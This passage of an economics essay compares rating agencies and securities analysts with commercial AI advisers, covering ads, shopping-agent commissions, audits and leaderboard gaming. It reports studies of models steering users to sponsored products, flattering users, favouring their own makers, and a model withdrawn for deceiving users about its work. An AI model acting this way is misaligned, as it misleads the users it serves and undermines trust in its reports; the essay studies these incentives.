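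Lu, Hou and colleagues (2018) are more sceptical in *The Integrity of Financial Analysts*. They studied 7,568 cases between 1994 and 2005 in which a company's quarterly profit was far above or below forecasts. When profit fell far below forecasts, affiliated analysts were less likely than others to downgrade the share, both before and after the settlement. But the data end in 2005, when many of the older analysts were probably still in their jobs. The result also fits Kadan and colleagues' finding that affiliated analysts remained reluctant to be negative.

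Separating analysts from bankers has limits. An analyst's pay can still depend on the whole firm's profits, including its bankers' fees, as several people told the GAO. In 2014 regulators fined ten banks a total of $43.5 million over allegations that they had offered favourable research to win work on a planned share sale by the retailer Toys "R" Us. The ten included Goldman Sachs and Citigroup, which had both signed the settlement.

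### The stars who left

Cutting analysts off from banking fees also made research a less attractive career. In a brief for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, Guan, Li, Lu and Wong report that the median bonus for analysts at one big bank fell from $940,007 in 2001 to $450,000 in 2005, adjusted for inflation. The share of investment banks' star analysts who left research rose from 5.1 per cent before the reforms to 11.8 per cent afterwards. Of those who left after the reforms, 31.1 per cent went to hedge funds, private equity or venture capital firms, up from 24.1 per cent before. The share of all star analysts who left for such firms therefore tripled, from about 1.2 to 3.7 per cent.

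The loss of bonuses is a convincing explanation for the departures. Stars at firms with little or no investment banking did not become more likely to leave, and among the banks' stars, departures were more common in industries that produced large banking fees. An increase in hedge fund hiring would not easily explain these differences. Investors lost some useful research, since share prices had responded more to the departing stars' opinions than to those of their replacements.

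Lower pay can also weaken an analyst's incentive to protect their reputation. The star in the earlier example refused a $100,000 bonus because a biased report had an expected cost of $180,000. If lower pay halved the value of the star's reputation, that cost would fall to $90,000 and the star would accept the bonus. A rule that reduces stars' pay therefore has to block bonuses for biased reports almost completely.

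### The end of the settlement

The settlement's special restrictions are no longer in force. A court removed some of them in 2010. On December 5, 2025, the SEC consented to end the rest (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*, SEC, 2025). A federal judge granted the request on December 16, according to NYU Law's entry *Morgan Stanley &amp; Co. Incorporated* in a database of enforcement cases.

The banks now follow Rule 2241, which the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), NASD's successor, adopted in 2015 for the whole industry. The main practical difference concerns conversations between bankers and analysts, which a lawyer or compliance officer often had to chaperone under the settlement. According to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025), the banks argued that Rule 2241 lets harmless conversations go ahead as long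 as firms manage conflicts of interest.

Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, warned in the *Wall Street Journal* that the change could corrupt analysts again. Robert Cook, FINRA's chief executive, replied in *Time to Move On* that the rule still bars bankers from reviewing draft research or influencing analysts' pay, and that it covers more than 250 firms that were never part of the settlement. Larocque's results partly support Levitt, because the earlier industry-wide rules did little at large banks outside the settlement. But Rule 2241 is more demanding than those rules, and if the 12 banks did change their culture, their research may stay less biased without chaperones.

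### Paying the agency before it decides

Rating agencies had a simpler conflict, since an issuer usually paid only if it liked the rating enough to publish it. In the summer of 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with Moody's, S&P and Fitch that issuers would pay for the initial analysis in advance, whatever the agency concluded.

In the model by Bolton and colleagues, this is enough to stop rating inflation. In the earlier example, the agency lied to earn a $1 million fee because the lie's expected cost was only $810,000. If the agency already had the $1 million, lying would gain it nothing and still put its reputation at risk.

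Upfront fees don't stop rating shopping, because issuers can still keep bad ratings private. If each agency is right 90 per cent of the time, a bad investment has a 10 per cent chance of getting a good rating from one honest agency, but a 19 per cent chance of getting at least one from two. In Bolton and colleagues' model, however, investors, issuers and agencies gain more in total from two honest agencies with shopping than from a single agency that inflates its ratings, so an agreement to charge upfront fees would be worth having even if it stopped inflated ratings but not shopping.

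An upfront fee could also make agencies careless. If proper analysis of a deal costs $200,000, an agency that has already been paid can save that money by guessing. In Bolton and colleagues' model, guessing doesn't hurt the agency's reputation, because investors punish lies but not honest mistakes. They conclude that agencies would make no effort and that issuers would stop hiring them because of this. They therefore want regulators to enforce minimum standards of analysis. The danger is smaller where accuracy depends mainly on an agency's general rating model, which it builds before any particular issuer pays.

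Upfront fees also don't remove a large client's influence over an agency. An agency that fears losing the client's future business has the same reason to favour it, no matter when the client pays for the current deal.

There was little chance to see whether the agreement worked. Bolton and colleagues cite a report that it covered only structured finance and would last three years. It began just as banks almost stopped creating structured securities. It also did not forbid further payments after the initial analysis.

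### Publishing every rating

If agencies also had to publish every rating that an issuer paid for, ratings shopping would end too. Together with upfront fees, this would produce the best outcome possible in Bolton and colleagues' model, given the quality of the agencies' information. Making issuers buy a rating from every major agency would have much the same effect.

The disclosure rule that the SEC proposed but did not adopt would have been hard to enforce. A banker can describe a deal to an agency over the phone and get a hint of the likely grade before asking for a rating. Bolton and colleagues suggest that a regulator might have to audit these contacts.

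### Making agencies liable

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, the main American financial reform after the crisis, made it easier to sue agencies and penalise them for bad ratings. An agency that lies therefore risks paying damages as well as losing future business. If it would lose $4.5 million of business when caught, and has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, it will lie for any extra fee above $450,000. If it would also have to pay $10 million in damages, the threshold rises to $1.45 million.

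But investors sue over ratings that were too high, not too low. Suppose a bond deserves BBB and has a 2 per cent chance of default, and a court cannot tell an honest mistake from a lie. Giving the honest rating then has an expected legal cost of $200,000, which the agency could avoid by rating the bond BB.

Agencies seem to have reacted in this way. In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found no evidence that the Act made corporate bond ratings more accurate. After it passed, agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades gave investors less information. *Fed Regs Fail* (2015), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, reports that agencies issued these false warnings nearly twice as often, and that share and bond prices fell only about half as much after these downgrades.

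Dimitrov and colleagues explain this with a 2001 model by the economist Stephen Morris, in which an honest adviser avoids saying what a biased one would say. After 2008 a high rating could look like a favour to the issuer, so even an agency that believed in it had reason to give a lower one. The lower ratings hurt some companies. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less after the Act than similar companies with no rating.

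Besides liability, another possible reason downgrades became less useful is that the Act ended an exemption that had let companies give agencies private information without telling the public. Research described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank’s Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017) found that companies then shared less bad news with agencies, which delayed downgrades. A downgrade moves prices less when investors already know of the trouble, even if the agency is honest.

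*Regulation, asset complexity, and the informativeness of credit ratings* (Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, 2022) provides some contrary evidence. It examined how market prices responded to rating changes and found that ratings became more informative after the Act, but that the effect depended on how complex the asset was. Corporate bonds are also a poor test of the Act's main benefit, because their ratings had been much less inflated than those of mortgage securities.

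Part of the liability never took effect for new mortgage securities. Congress repealed the rule that had shielded agencies from liability when issuers quoted their ratings in offering documents. In response, the agencies refused to let issuers quote the ratings. SEC rules required those ratings in many public offerings of asset-backed securities, so the refusal was about to halt the market. Within days, the SEC's staff said they would not enforce the requirement, so issuers could sell the securities without quoting ratings and the agencies avoided the new liability.

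### Letting someone else choose

A large issuer's power over an agency comes from its freedom to hire another one. Mathis and colleagues propose removing that freedom with a "platform-pays" model, in which the issuer would pay a central body, such as an exchange, that would choose and pay the agency. The issuer could then no longer reward a lenient agency with its next deal or shop for a better grade.

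The US Senate voted for a similar scheme in May 2010. Under an amendment by Senator Al Franken, a board overseen by the SEC would have assigned an agency to give each new structured security its first rating. Opponents argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well, and that investors might take the assignment as an official endorsement. In the final Act, Congress told the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC published its study in 2012 and held a public discussion the next year, but never created the board.

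The objection about guaranteed work is strongest if the board assigns agencies at random, since a careless agency would get as many deals as a careful one. A board could instead give more work to agencies with better records. Reputation would then matter again, but the board judging it would gain nothing from high ratings. The board would still have to wait years for enough defaults to compare the agencies' accuracy, and in a boom it might reward the most lenient agency because the deals it rated had not yet defaulted.

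## Do commercial AI advisers meet the conditions for reputational discipline?

Analysts' research at the big banks became less biased after regulators cut the links between research and banking fees. A company that supplies an AI adviser may also earn money from what the system recommends. Users mostly have to rely on the company's promises, and how far they can trust those promises depends on what the company would lose by breaking them.

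### Whose reputation is at stake?

The developer of an AI model, rather than the model itself, collects the fees and loses income when a customer leaves. The developer also trains the model, sets the price and decides when to replace it. Fear of losing a reputation can therefore make AI advice more honest only by changing what the developer does. The model is in much the same position as the software S&P used to rate CDOs, which had no reputation of its own to protect.

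Analysts' personal reputations sometimes provided a safeguard in addition to the firm's reputation. A star analyst could refuse a banker's request because rival banks would hire them. An AI model can't resign, and a developer that finds it too cautious can retrain it. The honesty of AI advice therefore seems to depend on the developer's reputation alone, and Fang and Yasuda found that a firm's reputation was a weak restraint when conflicts of interest were severe. The developer's employees have reputations too, but users rarely know who trained a model.

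Even which company a model favors can depend on what someone tells it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports 72 experiments, including some in which models matched words with names. The models overwhelmingly paired good qualities with their own names, companies and chief executives rather than with competitors'. When the researchers told a model that it was a different one, its preferences changed to match the new identity.

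Another business often stands between the developer and the user. A travel site, for example, can build an assistant on a developer's model and give it instructions. If the assistant steers a customer to an expensive flight, the customer may blame the site, the developer or nobody, so each company risks less damage to its reputation than if it gave the advice alone.

### Who pays for AI advice?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sells subscriptions and charges businesses for using its models. In February 2026 it began testing ads in the United States, shown only to adults who use ChatGPT free or on its cheapest plan, Go, which costs $8 a month. In August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year and that more than a billion people used ChatGPT each week. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached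 $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), the annual rate rose from $2 billion before the holiday season to $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on November 30.

Even at that holiday rate, ads bring in at most about $3 a year for each weekly user, while a Go subscriber in the US pays $96. If a scandal over sponsored answers drove away one Go subscriber, OpenAI would lose as much as it earns by showing ads to 32 average users. In the model by Mathis and colleagues, a rating agency stays honest if a scandal would destroy enough of its income from other work. OpenAI may be in that position for now, but only if subscribers would leave over what happened in the free version.

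Agents that act for users can create a more direct conflict of interest. Meta released Muse, an agent that browses the web, sends e-mails and books travel, in September 2026, and more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set it up in the first six weeks. Muse is free for ordinary use, but Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Shopping is already its most common use, and the average purchase is over $200.

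Suppose Meta charged every seller 3 per cent of each sale. It would earn $6 if Muse's user spent $200, $9 if the user spent $300, and nothing if the user took Muse's advice not to buy. Meta would therefore have a reason to encourage users to buy and to spend more. Rating agencies had a similar incentive when issuers paid only for the ratings they published. Between sellers offering the same price, Meta would have a reason to favour one only if some paid higher fees than others, or none at all.

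OpenAI's agents, called Dots, are available only on paid plans. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a user who bought a television a few weeks before the shop cut its price by $300. The agent notices the price cut, checks the shop's price-match policy and prepares a refund request. A company funded by subscriptions has good reason to offer this service, whereas one funded by sales commissions might have to return part of its commission. But OpenAI may not rely on subscriptions for long. At the launch of Dots, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters to expect a mass-market product for billions of people someday, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

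A developer that earns money from both advertising and subscriptions has some reason to improve its free advice and some reason to keep it worse. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of AI platforms, assumes that a more capable assistant makes advertising more valuable because it understands better what the user wants. According to the paper, however, improving the free version also reduces how much subscribers will pay to avoid the ads.

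### What do developers promise?

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) calls its main rule "answer independence". Under this rule, ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI labels them and keeps them separate, at first in a box below the answer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that one system writes the reply and another chooses the ad. S&P similarly separated its fee negotiators from its analysts, but its commercial staff still found ways to pressure the analysts. The reliability of OpenAI's separation likewise depends on the managers who control both systems.

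Other companies have been similarly cautious. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compared the official documents for several AI services and found that most used clearly labelled sponsored units. Google goes somewhat further than OpenAI, since in some markets its ads can appear within the AI summaries above its search results as well as around them. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta has promised to keep conversations with Muse away from its advertising business. That promise covers what Meta does with the conversations, so a commission on sales could influence Muse's advice without breaking it.

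A public promise can strengthen reputational discipline by making dishonesty easier to recognise. Because OpenAI has said that its answers are independent, it could not defend a paid recommendation as an ordinary business practice without admitting that it had broken its word.

But developers can also change their rules. OpenAI's first tests kept ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that by August 2026 the company was accepting some health and finance advertisers and had changed its advertising rules four times since March. This did not necessarily break the original promise, because OpenAI could accept a health company's ads without showing ads beside medical questions. Still, users who want to hold OpenAI to its rules have to keep track of the changes.

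### Do users notice when a sponsor influences the answer?

Models will often put a sponsor ahead of the user if their instructions encourage it. In Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, 23 models had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Their instructions gently encouraged them to favour the sponsor. Eighteen recommended the sponsored flight more than half of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of cases, GPT-5.1 in about 50, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28.

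The differences between models suggest that developers can train a model to resist such instructions. The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, so the results don't show that any developer sells its recommendations. But a business that builds an assistant could write similar instructions without the developer's involvement.

Users can protect themselves quite easily if they suspect a problem. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test on ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, and tried replies that an ordinary customer could type. The best reply cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in the open-source models and to zero in OpenAI's. But a user who trusts the assistant has no reason to send such a reply, just as a small investor who trusted a "buy" rating had no reason to check who employed the analyst.

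In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether people notice when an AI promotes sponsored products. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, and secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored. Some participants used a search engine, and the others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

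| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in identifying them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

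The last column shows how many of the books participants named as promoted were actually promoted, counting zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Only 22.3 per cent of the people the chatbot openly tried to persuade reported any bias. The labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose, perhaps because a label identifies the promoted product but doesn't show how the chatbot is arguing for it. The models often made the other books less appealing by adding warnings to their descriptions or describing them in flat, uninviting terms.

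User complaints would also be a poor guide to which advisers are dishonest. The study's figures imply that about 10 per cent of participants reported bias even when the chatbot described every book neutrally. When the chatbot tried to persuade them and hide the attempt, 14.6 per cent reported bias. A developer that received a few more complaints than its rivals could plausibly dismiss them as noise.

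The experiment probably makes steering look easier than it is for a real adviser. Participants expected the book as a gift, so they had little to lose from a poor choice, and each used the chatbot only once. Over a year of bad purchases, some would presumably become suspicious. The results also give some support to the way OpenAI shows ads now. Putting sponsored books first had little effect on people's choices when the chatbot did not argue for them, and an ad in a separate box is closer to that kind of placement than to a sales pitch.

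### Can outsiders tell a sponsor's influence from an honest error?

Researchers can test an AI adviser in a way that was impossible with a rating agency. Nobody could ask Moody's to rate the same mortgage pool 1,000 times under different names. With an AI model, a researcher can ask for a choice between two equally good products 1,000 times and swap the brand names at random. If the model had no preference, it would choose each brand about half of the time, with a standard error of

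√(0.5 × 0.5/1,000) = 1.6 percentage points.

A model that chose one brand 60 per cent of the time would be more than six standard errors from neutral, much too far to attribute to chance. A single shopper could not detect this bias.

But the test would not show why the model preferred that brand. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that models almost always favour certain brands when products are otherwise identical, even without payment. The models learn about these brands from training data that includes reviews, endorsements and product histories. The preference disappeared when the products differed in quality. A commercial slant should therefore be easiest to recognise when the model recommends a worse product, as in the flight test.

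*Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) found similar preferences in investment advice and suggested that developers' commercial interests may contribute to them. Training data alone could also produce these preferences, as the paper explained, so its results can't distinguish between the two causes. A model that recommends its maker's products may likewise be showing the unprompted self-preference found in the word-matching tests. The developer gains either way, and could leave a profitable bias uncorrected even if it never asked for one, much as managers at the rating agencies delayed better models that would have lost them business.

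Timing would provide better evidence, as it did when S&P began charging companies in 1974. Researchers could check whether a model recommends a company more often after the company starts to advertise, and whether recommendations of rivals that don't advertise change in the same way. This would be harder if the developer released a new model at the same time, since the training data would have changed too.

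Firm proof would still require internal records. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that users can't check whether a developer has adjusted its answers to favour a product, because they can't see the training data or the fine-tuning (later training that shapes a model's behaviour). Investors had the same problem with rating agencies until investigators obtained the e-mails. Outsiders also see less of AI advice than they did of ratings, which were mostly public, because most chatbot conversations are private.

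### Do people leave an adviser that flatters them?

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. No sponsor has to pay for it, and users may return to a system that does it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how common it was in 11 models, using 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other members had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

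Cheng and colleagues then tested how people respond to flattery. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in such a quarrel and read an AI reply that either supported or criticised them. In another, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

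People who got the supportive chatbot in the live conversations were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers about 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted it more and rated their chances of using it again 13 per cent higher. Participants described the supportive chatbot as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one.

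Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a longer version in *Science* with another experiment, in which they told some people that a human had written the reply. These people trusted the advice more than those who thought it came from an AI did, but flattery affected both groups' judgement about equally.

The comparison may exaggerate how much people like flattery, because the other chatbot didn't just decline to flatter people but told them they had behaved badly. Some would probably have preferred a balanced adviser to both. The study also recorded only what people said, after a single conversation, about using the chatbot again, not whether they did. Still, the result held in all the experiments, and it is easy to believe that people enjoy hearing they were right.

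If users prefer advisers that flatter them, they reward the fault that reputation is supposed to punish. Suppose flattery drives away the 2 per cent of users who see through it but keeps another 5 per cent who would otherwise have left. The developer gains customers by giving worse advice, even if nobody pays it to do so. Investors who trusted ratings rewarded the agencies only indirectly, through the issuers, whereas users can reward an AI adviser directly. Charging users instead of sponsors therefore does nothing to discourage flattery, although it removes the main conflict of interest found in issuer-pays ratings.

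OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (March 2026) reported that the test ads had no impact on the company's measures of consumer trust. But a measure of trust can't show whether an adviser deserves it, because people in the sycophancy experiments trusted the worse adviser more.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The best evidence that users can discipline a developer comes from an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model praised users so extravagantly that many complained and mocked it in public. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, much faster than any rating agency corrected its mortgage ratings, and acknowledged that it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback.

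Several conditions for reputational discipline held at once. The flattery was obvious, a great many people encountered it in the same week, and they could post the replies publicly. OpenAI could also restore the earlier model quickly and cheaply. It had no sponsor to offend, unlike a rating agency, which would have angered the issuers that paid it by downgrading thousands of securities.

Milder flattery did not have the same effect. The supportive replies in the imagined quarrels came from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, months before the update that caused the outcry. Reputation seems to have worked here much as it did with corporate bond ratings, preventing a large, visible exaggeration while smaller ones continued.

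In September 2026 OpenAI also announced that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra before release, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Abandoning a finished model is expensive, so this is evidence that the company cares about being reliable. But customers who pay an agent to do a job soon notice if the work is missing, so a fault that users don't notice and that brings in money would be a harder test.

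### How easily can users go elsewhere?

Someone who dislikes a chatbot's answers can try a rival's within minutes, or put the same question to both. Regulators once required many investors to use recognised rating agencies, but no regulator requires people to consult a particular chatbot. This ease of switching should make developers more careful, at least about faults that users can see.

Agents will probably make switching harder. A Dot learns its user's preferences and takes on continuing responsibilities, such as watching for apartments or looking for business leads. A user who switches has to reconnect accounts and teach the new agent what the old one knew. Suppose that takes time and trouble worth $100 to the user. A user who expected to change agents in a year anyway could then stay with an agent they knew was steering them into overpaying by $50 a year.

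Switching also helps users only if a rival model is better. Salvi and colleagues found that the five models did not differ significantly in how well they sold sponsored books. But the models in the flight test behaved very differently from one another, so a user who knew the results could have chosen a more protective one.

Business customers are better placed to choose, because a company buying AI for its staff can test several models on its own work and repeat the tests after each update. Developers have reason to satisfy such customers, just as analysts were more cautious about shares that large institutions owned. But this may not protect people who use the free version. OpenAI, for example, keeps ads out of its business plans. Henry Blodget was franker with institutional clients than with the public, and a developer could likewise satisfy its professional customers while giving everyone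 else worse advice.

Some business customers want biased advice because they sell the products being recommended. A shop that builds a sales assistant may test several models and choose the one that produces the most sales. If enough customers choose this way, developers will have a reason to make models follow sponsors' instructions more closely, much as issuers' freedom to choose their rating agency gave agencies a reason to be lenient.

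### Is it the same adviser after an update?

Salvi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 in January and February 2026, and by September OpenAI was launching Dots with GPT-6 Astra. A good record with one model is weak evidence about the next, because new training can change how a model treats sponsors or how much it flatters users. The developer can also change the instructions it gives an existing model without changing the model's name.

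The company's name outlasts its models, so the company can still lose its reputation. But because it updates them often, it can easily answer criticism by saying that the faulty model is gone. Sometimes this is true, as with GPT-4o. If customers forgave each model's faults without asking why the company kept producing them, this answer could also let the company escape its past, as an adviser can by taking a new name.

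### Growth and the fall in AI shares

A company that expects to grow has more future business to protect. If the adviser with a $4.5 million reputation expects its yearly profit of $500,000 to grow by 5 per cent a year, its reputation is worth

0.9 × 1.05 × $500,000/(1 − 0.9 × 1.05) = $8.6 million.

If the adviser expected to grow and had a 22 per cent chance of being caught, it would refuse any extra fee for misreporting up to $1.9 million. If it expected no growth, that limit would fall to about $1 million. If it also ran short of cash and valued next year's dollar at 80 cents instead of 90, its reputation would be worth $2 million, and it would misreport for any extra fee above $440,000.

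AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, as investors worried about the returns on AI spending. The fall could make developers less patient, though not necessarily dishonest, if they found it harder to raise money or came to expect less growth. Heavy spending can also put pressure on a company to find income quickly. Meta spent almost $35 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter, and its free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, was minus $2.1 billion. Sunny writes in *Meta's Muse AI* that Zuckerberg wants to earn money from Muse sooner because of its costs. That plan was public before the worst of the fall in November, so the fall can't have caused it.

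Falling share prices could also have the opposite effect, because a developer that can no longer attract investors with promises of growth may depend more on keeping its subscribers, and so have more to lose from a scandal. Which effect is stronger probably depends on who pays the developer. Temporary rises in advertising income are a clearer danger, since Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model predicts that advisers become less careful when fees are high for only a short time. ChatGPT's advertising revenue was 50% higher after Cyber Monday than before the holidays, and a developer tempted to sell its answers to advertisers would have the most to gain in weeks like that.

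### AI advisers beside agencies and analysts

AI advisers seem to meet some of the conditions better than rating agencies did, because users can leave and researchers can repeat a question as often as they like. They do worse where the user can't recognise bad advice or prefers it. The AI column of the table is partly inference, because researchers wrote the instructions used in the experiments, and agents such as Muse are only a few months old.

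| Condition | Rating agencies | Securities analysts | AI advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Mostly the issuer, who also chooses the agency | Investors, through trading commissions, and companies, through banking fees | Users and advertisers, and soon sellers, through commissions |
| Do users notice bad advice? | After defaults, often years later | Within months for profit forecasts, less clearly for recommendations | Seldom at the time, unless the fault is extreme |
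| Can outsiders trace it to motive and not error? | Rarely without internal records | Partly, by comparing affiliated analysts with others | They can measure a slant by repeating questions, but can't easily show its cause |
| Do users leave? | Rarely, because rules and issuers keep the agency in business | Professionals discount the advice, while many small investors follow it | They easily can, but many prefer flattery, and agents make leaving harder |
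| Does the adviser stay the same? | The firm does, though it may loosen its standards quietly | Analysts keep their names when they change jobs | The company keeps its name, but may replace the model within months |

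## What would make an AI adviser's record worth relying on?

Few users can tell from their own conversations whether an AI adviser is honest, so its reputation has to rest largely on published tests and outside auditors. These help only if the developer can't choose the auditors or which results the public sees. Issuers had both powers over rating agencies, and AI developers now have something close to both.

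### Twenty-seven variants of one model

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of AI models, run by an organisation called Arena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores, on a scale where the chance that model A beats model B is

1/(1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead should therefore win about 64 per cent of the time.

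Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 2 million of these contests and found that some developers had tested several variants of a model privately, under aliases, and could then choose which score to publish. In March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 private variants in the main ranking and another 16 in a separate ranking for models that interpret images. Google had 10 in the main ranking between January and March, and academic laboratories had none.

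A developer can gain from this through luck alone. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena correctly replied that the gap was ordinary noise because the two scores' margins of error overlapped, but a developer with many entries can benefit from that noise. Margins of about 20 points imply a standard deviation of about 11. By the calculation used earlier for ratings, the best of 27 identical entries would score about 21 points too high on average. Arena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and points out that the error disappears as new votes come in.

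Developers can also gain by finding the variant that voters actually prefer. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, although luck may explain part of that gap too. The size of the usual gain is unclear. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in a simulation in their summary, but about 50 points from testing 20 in their main text. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores themselves. The researchers also couldn't see Meta's or Google's private scores, so they can't show how much either company benefited.

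Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer with models in the ranking, and they began the study after noticing that voters seldom saw one of its models. Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as Arena's system could handle, and that Cohere had tested more unreleased models in early 2025 than OpenAI or xAI.

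Arena promised some changes. If a developer had tested more than ten models at once, Arena would label the published score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after the release. But it did not agree to the researchers' first demand, that it publish the private scores. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which contained the rules at the time, now carries a notice that it is out of date and that a newer version exists.

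### How close is this to rating shopping?

An issuer shopping for ratings asks several agencies to rate one bond, while a developer on Chatbot Arena had one pool of voters judge several models. Publishing only the best result has the same effect in both cases, and outsiders don't know how many attempts came before it.

Shopping for ratings does nothing for investors, because a bond is equally risky whichever rating the issuer publishes. Testing AI models is different because a developer that tests 27 variants may find a better model and release it, which Arena considers a good use of its ranking. But users benefit only if the developer releases the variant that earned the score, and Singh and colleagues found that Arena did not guarantee this. Voters' tastes also have to match users' interests, which is doubtful where people prefer flattery.

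New votes also correct a lucky score within weeks or months, whereas a bond may take years to default. Voters don't know whose model they are judging, so a developer can't threaten to take its business to more lenient ones.

A developer can still tailor its model to the voters. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but the model improved little on other tasks. Arena replied that the test consisted of 500 fixed questions graded by an AI model, so the result did not apply to its live ranking. Even so, the experiment shows that a developer can greatly improve a narrow score without making a model much better in general.

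### Who chooses and pays the auditors?

An auditor with access to the company can examine a model's training methods and instructions as well as its answers, which are all that voters see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that philanthropists and developers fund most of this work. Developers take part voluntarily and negotiate confidential contracts that set the scope of each assessment and what the evaluator may publish. An evaluator that wants to examine a developer's next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one, even if it charges nothing. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people specialise full-time in evaluating the safety of the most advanced systems.

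Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrates both arrangements. In September 2026 it hired the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly but acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a damning report could hurt its sales. In October Anthropic gave similar access to METR, a non-profit evaluator, which will publish its results, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

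Outside audits are also part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of six companies signed on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no legal duty, and President Trump said that AI firms should police themselves.

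In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire auditors by December 31. They have until January 31, 2027, to adopt minimum internal standards, so an auditor may start work before there is a standard to audit against. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

These audits may reduce serious dangers, but they were not designed to test whether advice is honest. The accord lists cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. An auditor could approve all of a company's controls without checking whether its shopping agent favours sellers that pay commission.

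### Separating payment from the answer

For AI advice, this remedy would require a developer to earn the same amount whatever its model recommends. Advertisements in a separate box come fairly close to this, but a commission on each sale does not. A company that runs a shopping agent could instead charge every seller the same yearly fee, so it wouldn't immediately earn more when a user bought something or chose a more expensive product. It would still want large sellers to renew, just as rating agencies wanted banks to bring them the next deal. An auditor would therefore also have to check whether sales staff can influence the model's training or instructions.

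A flat fee might bring in less than commissions, which is a problem because someone has to pay for free advice. ChatGPT's advertising revenue suggests that a developer can earn a lot without selling influence over its answers. But replacing commissions with a flat fee would not discourage flattery.

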